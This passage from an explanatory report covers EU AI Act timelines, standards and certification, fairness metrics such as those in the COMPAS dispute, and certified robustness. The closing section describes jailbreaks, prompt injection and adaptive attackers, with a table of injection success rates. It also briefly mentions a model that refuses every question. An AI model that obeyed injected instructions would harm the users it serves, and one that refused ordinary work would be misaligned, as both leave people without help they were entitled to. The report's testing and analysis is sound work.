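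Legislators responded by postponing most of the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

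The text that the Council of the EU (2026) decided on also clarifies a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and still be selling it some years later without having tested it against Article 15.

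Under the amendment, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those points. This does not extend to accuracy or robustness to accidents.

Critics disagree about whether the delay went too far or achieved too little. Raposo (2026), in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that the EU had only bought itself time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. One can accept her point about time without sharing that objection, because a provider who doesn't know what "appropriate" means in 2026 gains little from sixteen more months unless somebody settles the meaning in the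 meantime.

CEN and CENELEC published one of the requested standards in October 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of Article 17, so it concerns how a provider organises its work and does not specify how accurate or robust the resulting system must be. Publication by the standards organisations does not bring the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a standard after publication and only then puts it forward for citation. According to the Parliament's briefing, the other standards were still in development.

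The standard that should eventually explain Article 15 is part of prEN 18229, a series called the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards institute DIN, gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft January 2027. The entry's abstract describes a document about transparency, presumably a leftover from Part 1. DIN also lists a Part 4, on accuracy alone, which the committee began on 4 August 2026. The numbering implies a Part 3, but neither entry gives its subject.

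Accuracy appears in the titles of two parts, which is a little odd, but the committee may be dividing up the work differently. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes terms, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Part 4 can hardly set one minimum accuracy for both exam scoring and credit checks. It is more likely to set out how providers should choose a metric, test the system and justify a threshold. In that case, providers will still decide what is accurate enough.

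Standards for general-purpose models, such as the language models used in chatbots, are further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following a code gives no presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

A committee's membership matters if its choices carry legal weight. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, January 2025). Civil society accounted for 9%. A committee without engineers from companies would write a poor standard, because they know how the systems work, but they may later have to meet the thresholds they choose.

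This problem is familiar and tolerable for most products, because the committee decides matters such as the strength of a ladder. AI standards also have to deal with discrimination and other fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged, in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, that combining fundamental rights with product safety law might look like a new challenge for standards, but it did not consider this a reason to abandon the method.

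Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. In August 2025 the Commission told the group that it had no documents showing who the experts worked for. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her suggestions two days later.

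The decision is mild and leaves the drafting with private organisations. Openness would let outsiders see who had argued for a given threshold, but it would not give a rejected job applicant a say in setting it.

### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have a more basic objection. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), which analyses the law as the Commission first proposed it, they argue that the EU equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing studies of trust in public bodies that use AI, they concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that it oversells what the law can achieve. They doubt that the Act will produce trust among citizens, and they warn that people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

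The warning about citizens' trust is a prediction, and a law could make systems safer without winning trust. The conceptual point seems stronger. Low risk is only part of what justifies relying on a system, which also has to do its job. A model that declines every question poses very little risk, but nobody has a reason to rely on it. It also matters who accepts the risk, since Article 9 leaves it mainly to the provider to judge which risks remain acceptable, while the job applicant or the patient bears much of the risk.

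There is still a good case for basing the law on risk. A provider cannot control how much strangers trust its product, and a statute that required AI to be "trustworthy" would give a judge almost no standard to apply. Risks are easier to investigate, since an inspector can ask what could go wrong, how often, and what the provider did about it. A risk-based law can also require less paperwork for a spam filter than for a surgical robot. Recital 27 defends the approach on these grounds, as the basis for proportionate and effective rules. The criticism therefore applies more to calling the outcome trustworthiness than to the rules themselves. Compliance with the Act is evidence only that a provider has dealt with certain risks.

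To get around the committee problem, a second article by the same researchers, *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), recommends that standards set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use can decide what is fair. If standards bodies answered the hard moral questions themselves, that would raise doubts about their legitimacy. If they looked for an existing consensus, they would often leave the questions to developers. Under the recommended approach, an employer and its works council would see the recruitment tool's error rates and agree on the threshold. That would suit a large employer with a works council, but a small firm that buys the software off the shelf would probably accept the vendor's default.

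### What certificates and labels attest

High-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark, which European products use to show compliance with EU law. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only listed use for which the Act provides for outside assessors. A CE mark on a recruitment tool will therefore mean that the vendor has assessed its own product and declared that it complies, not that the tool has passed an independent test. The mark still gives buyers some assurance, because a false declaration exposes the vendor to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

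ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary standard for an *AI management system*, which means an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The auditor checks, for instance, whether somebody has assessed the risks of a system, whether managers review the assessment, and whether the organisation corrects problems it finds. The certificate applies to the organisation and doesn't grade any particular system, so a certified organisation could still produce a bad one.

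VDE SPEC 90012 (2022), from the German engineering association VDE, describes a product by grading it on five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability). It breaks each value down into criteria, then indicators, and finally *observables*, which an assessor can check. For transparency, the assessor might check whether the provider has documented where the training data came from, with better grades for fuller documentation. The assessor combines the results into a grade from A to G for each value, like the energy label on a refrigerator. Because each value keeps its own grade, buyers can still see an F for privacy when a product has an A for transparency. The specification sets no minimum grade, so a product with an F can still carry the label, and the buyer has to decide whether to accept it.

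AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, includes software that tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability. For other principles, such as accountability, a company using it answers a checklist and supplies documents as evidence. The company can run the whole procedure on its own premises and obtain a report. AI Verify has no pass mark, and its makers do not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

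The health-care algorithm shows why these differences matter. Its vendor might well have earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since a company can assess risks diligently without questioning its choice of target. A fairness test that compared predictions with recorded costs for each group would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same. A graded label would have exposed the problem only if one of its observables covered the use of cost as a stand-in for illness. The certificate, the test result and the label could all have been accurate within their scope while the programme continued to pass over sicker patients.

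### The argument over independent certification

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that certificates should cover such real-world results. They start from George Akerlof's "market for lemons" argument. If buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. An AI company that spends heavily on safety is in the same position when a competitor makes identical claims in its brochure. Publishing more information may not help, because rivals and people who might sue can also use an honest account of a system's weaknesses.

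The paper compares ten existing instruments and rates each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. It rates both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's high-risk rules "strong" on assurance and coverage of a system's life cycle, but on impact it rates ISO/IEC 42001 "none" and the AI Act "partial". None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could therefore satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and NIST's framework and still sell a product that has no measurable benefit for anyone.

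As a remedy, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rest on evidence that many companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger proof of benefit. An institution independent of the AI industry would do the checking and continue it after release. They model the tiers on LEED, a rating for green buildings, and the route to adoption on SOC 2, a data security audit that became almost compulsory once large customers insisted on it.

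These precedents show that a voluntary certificate can spread, but not that it would measure the right thing for AI, where harm and benefit vary far more between uses than between office buildings. LEED also gives partial credit, so a building can make up for poor performance in one area with good performance in another. Applied to AI, this would conflict with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. Papakonstantinou and colleagues partly address this by requiring a minimum level of risk control before benefits count, but someone would have to set that minimum.

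Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, are more sceptical of what marks achieve. They analysed the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which in July 2025 had 938 entries, including 24 trust or quality marks. The marks most often addressed the late stages of a system's life, when developers validate it and organisations run it. Far fewer dealt with planning, design or data collection. By the time an auditor arrives, a flaw from those early stages may be too expensive to fix, and the company may settle for meeting the formal requirements. The study counted the labels the OECD had given each entry. It did not check those labels or test whether any mark works, so it shows what the schemes aim at but little about their effects.

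One paper calls for more evidence from systems in use and the other for more attention to design, and both would have helped in the health-care case. A reviewer at the design stage could have questioned the choice of cost as the target, and researchers did find the mistake later from patients' actual health. An audit of a system in use can catch a design mistake only if the auditor measures something other than the target the developer chose.

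A certificate of benefit would also raise again the question of who decides what counts as benefit. For a programme with limited places, benefit could mean better health for the sickest patients, fewer emergency admissions or lower spending, and each definition would favour different patients. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the communities affected to help define it. That would give patients a role they barely have in JTC 21, but a certifier that depends on vendors' fees would have a reason to prefer a definition those vendors can meet.

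## How is a principle such as fairness turned into a number?

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics but lets them choose the metrics. They have many fairness metrics to choose from, because researchers have put more work into measuring fairness than any other principle on the lists. That work has shown that several sensible measures conflict, so a system that does well on one will often do badly on another.

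To turn the principle that a system should treat people fairly into a requirement, somebody has to decide whom to compare and what should be equal between them. Most technical work compares groups, such as men and women, and requires some rate to be the same in each. This leaves out much of what people mean by fairness. The European guidelines treat being able to contest a decision as part of fairness, but equal rates don't give a rejected applicant any way to do so. Equal rates also don't guarantee that the system treats two similar people alike, since its decisions can be arbitrary within each group even when the rates match.

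### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 retired miners and 1,000 retired office workers for a lung disease. Half of the miners and a fifth of the office workers have it. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. The test either flags a person or clears them. Doctors take a tissue sample from everyone it flags, and the procedure is unpleasant and slightly dangerous. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means a person has the disease, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the test flags them, and $a$ and $b$ are the two groups.

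*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the test to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)$$

This formula does not depend on who is ill. At the clinic, it would mean taking as many samples from office workers as from miners, which makes little sense when miners have the disease more often. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

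*Equal error rates* requires the test to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the test flags, and the false negative rate is the share of ill people whom it clears:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, b)$$

$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, a) = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, b)$$

*Equal predictive value* requires a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. Among the people whom the test flags, the same share should really be ill:

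$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, b)$$

Equal error rates and equal predictive value are different requirements, although both sound like descriptions of a test that works equally well for everybody. If the test has a predictive value of 80% in both groups and misses 20% of the ill people in both, the rest of the table follows.

| | Miners | Office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
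| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill and cleared | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
| Healthy but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A healthy miner is four times as likely as a healthy office worker to undergo a needless procedure. Nobody designed the test to be harder on miners. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, as an identity in Chouldechova's paper shows. Write $p$ for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of $N$ people, the test correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, which at a predictive value of 80% is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing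 the number of wrong flags by the number of healthy people, $(1-p)N$, gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

For the miners this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For the office workers it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs, and the clinic can't change it by adjusting the test.

The clinic can choose which inequality to accept. To bring the miners' false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the test would have to miss 80% of the ill miners instead of 20%. The clinic could instead hold both error rates at 20% in both groups. The test would then flag 160 healthy office workers along with the 160 ill ones, so only half of the flagged office workers would be ill. Chouldechova prefers to give up equal predictive value in at least some cases, and notes that one way to do so is to set a different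 cut-off for each group. That is awkward when the groups are races, because two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race.

### The impossibility result

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for such scores. They set three conditions:

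- *Calibration within groups*: of the miners who get a score of 30%, 30% are ill, and the same holds for office workers and for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class*: healthy miners and healthy office workers get the same average score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: ill miners and ill office workers get the same average score.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy people and $y$ the average score of ill people, which the two balance conditions make the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

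$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

For the miners, with $p = 0.5$, this gives $x = 1-y$. For the office workers, with $p = 0.2$, it gives $4x = 1-y$. Both equations hold only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so every healthy person scores 0% and every ill person scores 100%.

Settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a panel of doctors as much as to software. (Chouldechova's identity, which concerns only flags, allows one more exception. If no flag is ever wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.)

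### COMPAS

The most famous dispute about a fairness metric concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every score above 4 as higher risk and checked who was arrested again within two years.

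| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that the predictive values were about the same, so a high score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both had their figures broadly right, but they were answering different questions. Northpointe measured how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to give him a high score anyway,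 and ProPublica's error rates measured that.

As Chouldechova points out, no tool with equal predictive values could have had equal error rates in this population. But this constraint explains only part of the gap. If the tool had also missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, but it was 1.9 times. Chouldechova also found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

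How much this matters depends on what courts do with the score. If a higher-risk rating added a year in jail, Chouldechova's formula would multiply that extra penalty by the difference in false positive rates. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants. If a high score instead brought help with housing or addiction, a false positive would mostly waste money, and the people with reason to complain would be those wrongly rated low risk. A high score in the health-care case was also a benefit.

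*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling its data, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but barely affects the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### A threshold from employment law

Two groups' rates are almost never exactly equal, so a tester needs a threshold for how much difference to allow. For demographic parity, testers often borrow the *four-fifths rule* from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. For example, if an employer hires 50% of its male applicants,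 agencies would generally treat hiring less than 40% of its female applicants as evidence of adverse impact.

The EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, issued *Title VII and AI* in 2023. According to JD Supra, this guidance applied the 1978 guidelines to hiring tools that use AI and called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb". Failing the rule does not settle a case, because an employer can still show that its procedure is job-related and necessary to the business.

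The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate, but it can mislead. If a tool passes 98% of men and 80% of women at the first stage, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule even though the tool rejects women at ten times the rate of men. If a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring two more women would have closed the gap. The rule also does not account for how many applicants in each group are qualified. If the clinic's test selected people for a job instead of a biopsy, its rates of 50% and 20% would give a ratio of 0.4, well below the 0.8 threshold, although its predictive value is the same in both groups.

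The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department's summary, the Office objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever they intended, which pressured them to discriminate by race. The EEOC then moved to withdraw the guidelines. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that applicants could still sue over unequal outcomes after a withdrawal.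 The experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking for such outcomes. Employers that do will still need a threshold, and may well keep using four-fifths out of habit.

### Does the number measure fairness?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply a method that social scientists have long used to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call each of these a *construct*. To measure a construct, a researcher has to link it to something observable, for example by treating income as a sign of social class, and every such link involves assumptions. A measure has *construct validity* to the degree that it captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between a construct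 and its measure, as when the American health-care algorithm used cost as a measure of need.

"Measurement and Fairness" first discusses whether a measure is *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Its example of an unreliable measure is a New York teacher's official effectiveness score, which went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. The paper then distinguishes seven kinds of validity. Its examples are mostly measures of people, such as teachers and defendants, but the same questions apply to a measure of fairness. The table applies them to the ratio behind the four-fifths rule, as a measure of whether a hiring tool is fair to women.

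| Kind of validity | What it asks | The selection ratio of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A tool that picks men on merit and women by lottery can get a perfect ratio, which looks wrong |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | The ratio ignores qualifications, accessibility and the chance to appeal |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same idea that researchers have already validated? | Tools with good ratios should also do well when experts review individual decisions |
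| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | An advertising campaign that attracts many unqualified women lowers the ratio, although the tool hasn't changed |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Tools with poor ratios should reject more women who then do well in similar jobs elsewhere |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already have good reason to believe? | Removing a question that penalises maternity leave should raise the ratio |
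| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | An employer may improve the ratio by discouraging weaker female applicants from applying |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Agreement with other measures can also make a measure seem more valid than it is. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, because they all share the same flaw.

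Fairness is harder to measure than social class because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", and they think this explains the COMPAS dispute. Equal error rates and equal predictive value measure different ideas of fairness, so the two sides were arguing about values while appearing to argue about statistics. The debate over whether to compare groups or individuals is also about values. To apply the rule that similar people should get similar treatment, somebody has to decide who counts as similar. Two applicants with the same exam results, for example, may have had very different schools.

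### Is choosing a metric a political decision?

One could reply that in that case the measurement has not failed, and that calling the choice between definitions of fairness a failure of validity misrepresents a political disagreement as a technical fault. A legislature that cares most about keeping innocent people out of jail can choose equal false positive rates, and one that wants judges to be able to rely on a score can choose equal predictive value. Democracies often make such choices, for instance when they decide how many guilty people they will let go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

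Much of this is right, and Jacobs and Wallach would accept it, since they want people to argue about values openly. In the American dispute over unequal outcomes in hiring, for example, no statistic can settle whether a procedure that nobody intended to be discriminatory is unfair. The impossibility results also support the reply, because better measurement won't remove the need to choose.

But the reply covers only the choice between ideas of fairness. Even after a legislature has chosen one, the data used to measure it can be inaccurate. COMPAS is supposed to predict crimes, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who count as not having reoffended may not have been caught.

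Incomplete arrest records can distort a fairness metric. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 commit another crime. In each district, a tool rates 300 of those 400 as high risk, along with 60 of the 600 who don't reoffend, so the true false positive rate is 10% in both. Now suppose police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one district and half in the other, regardless of their rating. An auditor using arrest records would calculate a false positive rate of 19% in the heavily policed district (135 of 700) and 26% in the lightly policed one (210 of 800). The auditor would report a bias that doesn't exist, and a provider who adjusted the tool to remove it would create a real one. A legislature can legitimately choose equal false positive rates as its standard, but that choice doesn't fix the gaps in arrest records.

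The reply also assumes that someone with the authority to choose has done so. With COMPAS, a company chose one metric and a newsroom chose another, and neither asked the defendants. Jacobs and Wallach object to this because a choice expressed in mathematics is hard for the people it affects to see. The AI Act partly repeats the problem for high-risk systems by leaving the metrics to providers. A company's choice may be sensible, but it has public legitimacy only if the public can find out about it and has some way to change it.

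### When the output is text

All of these measures require a yes-or-no output or a numerical score, and most also require a correct answer to compare it with. A language model that writes a job reference produces neither a decision nor a score, and no single reference is the correct one. If the model describes one nurse as "caring" and another as "brilliant", a table of true and false positives cannot record the difference.

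One way around this is to make the model choose between options. Benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ test for stereotyped associations or biased choices, and the tester counts how often the model favours the stereotype. This gives a clear number, but *BiAxisBias* (2026) cites several studies in which the conclusions about a model changed with the prompt's wording, its formatting or the design of the answer options, which Jacobs and Wallach would class as a problem of reliability. *BiAxisBias* therefore keeps the stereotypes fixed, varies the test conditions, and examines whether spreading the same number of questions over more conditions gives a better estimate. Even then, it treats the result as an estimate for a stated set of conditions, not as the model's true bias.

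The test questions can also be flawed. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that many widely used datasets represent some groups poorly, contain patterns that come from how people labelled them, or give different results depending on the metric. A low bias score on such a dataset may result as much from the questions as from the model's behaviour.

Another approach lets the model write freely and changes one detail of the request. A tester could ask for career advice once as Maria and once as Mark and compare the two replies. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes CAFFE, a framework of this kind that covers nine categories of bias and uses software to score how similar two replies are in meaning. The paper's final results use a similarity threshold of 0.9, but the tester sets the threshold and judges whether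 a difference is unfair.

Similarity is a doubtful measure of fairness, as the paper acknowledges. If Maria has asked about her rights during pregnancy, Mark's reply should differ from hers. But two references can be nearly identical except that one recommends the candidate for promotion and the other for a supporting role. A similarity score could flag the pregnancy advice as unfair and miss the references. Raising the threshold to catch the references would also flag more harmless differences.

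Testers can also ask a second language model to judge the text, which costs little and can pick up subtler differences, but the judge then needs testing too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's categories to such judges. Suppose a judge gives higher marks to longer references, and the model writes longer references for men. The test would then show a large bias in favour of men, even if the extra sentences were padding that employers would ignore. This fault is a lack of *discriminant validity*. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts that category and convergent validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks, so the concern extends beyond fairness.

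Some uses of language models make the problem easier. When a company has a model read job applications and choose whom to interview, the output is again a decision, so an auditor can calculate selection rates. With records of how people later performed, the auditor can also calculate some of the error rates. But those records exist only for the applicants the company hired, so the auditor still can't tell how many good candidates the model turned away.

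## How are robustness and privacy measured, and what do they cost?

A fairness metric describes how a system performed on the cases tested. For robustness and privacy, researchers can sometimes prove a limit that also holds for untested cases. But each proof covers something narrower than what the principles call "robustness" or "privacy", and the protection usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Accuracy under shift and under attack

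*Accuracy under shift* is the share of correct outputs on cases from conditions the developer did not expect. A spam filter built for office mail might classify 99% of office messages correctly but only 93% of a school's. A tester measures this by collecting the school's mail and counting how many messages the filter classifies correctly. The result holds for that school and perhaps for similar ones.

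*Accuracy under attack* is stricter. A case counts as correct only if the system gets every altered version right, up to some size of alteration. If $f$ is the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct answer and $r$ the largest change the attacker can make, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = P\big(f(x') = y \text{ for every } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x\big)$$

Nobody can test every altered version of even a small photograph. Testing only some attacks can overestimate a system's robustness, because a better attack may exist. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within distance $r$ alters the system's answer. It can underestimate robustness, because the system may also withstand changes that nobody can prove it withstands.

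A common way to get certificates for images is *randomised smoothing*:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the majority vote.
3. Calculate how far the image could move before the majority might change.

The third step is easy to follow when the noise on each brightness value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\lambda$ and $+\lambda$. Define distance as the sum of the changes to all the brightness values. Moving the image by $r$ then affects at most a share $r/2\lambda$ of the votes. If a share $p$ of the copies voted for the winner, the result is safe as long as

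$$p - \frac{r}{2\lambda} > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and 90% of the votes, the guarantee reaches a distance of 1.6. With 60% of the votes it reaches only 0.4. More noise extends the reach but also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. (In practice $p$ is an estimate from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.)

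*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The best of the older methods, from 2020, classified 69.8% of the images correctly with a guarantee out to distance 0.5, but only 29.2% with a guarantee out to 3.0. The paper's new method reached 84.3% at 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. However, it relies on a simplified approximation of the model around each image, so its guarantee depends on how good that approximation is.

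The guaranteed region is still tiny. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.0 allows a change of only about a thousandth in each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A photograph of the same object taken in fog or from another angle would be much further from the original.

### Why certificates say little about free text

For text, the usual distance is the number of changed tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The certificate in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) covers inputs that differ by at most a stated number of tokens. The method hides random parts of the text instead of adding noise.

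A simplified example shows how far this can go. Suppose a classifier judges a 100-word message by looking at ten random words, does this many times, and takes a vote. If an attacker changes five words, 58% of the samples contain none of them, because

$$\binom{95}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.58$$

In the worst case, the other 42% of the votes all change, so the result is safe only if the winner had more than 92%. If the attacker changes seven words, 53% of the samples contain at least one of them, and even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the result, so the limit is six words. Showing the classifier fewer words at a time, such as five, would raise the limit, but it would understand even less of the message.

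Rephrasing a request changes far more than six words in a hundred. A pharmacist would treat "Is this safe in pregnancy?" and "I'm expecting, can I take it?" as the same question, though they share almost no words. Even a one-word change, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) deals with part of this problem by filtering for changes that preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps, but these are still small edits. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image in a prompt that combines an image with text. According to the paper, a general and meaningful certificate for the text would need new concepts as well as new algorithms.

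### How testers attack language models

Without certificates, developers rely on attacking their own models or paying others to do so. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request so that the model helps when it should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Testers can replay a fixed set of known attacks or use an *adaptive* attacker, which learns from the model's responses to improve its attempts.

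Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reports prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used both a fixed set of attacks and adaptive attackers. The fixed set has 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions and covers several kinds of task. The adaptive attackers made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Attacker | Successful attempts, Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, Opus 5 |
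|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger adaptive | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger adaptive, with an added safeguard that scans what the model reads | 12.80% | 18.21% |

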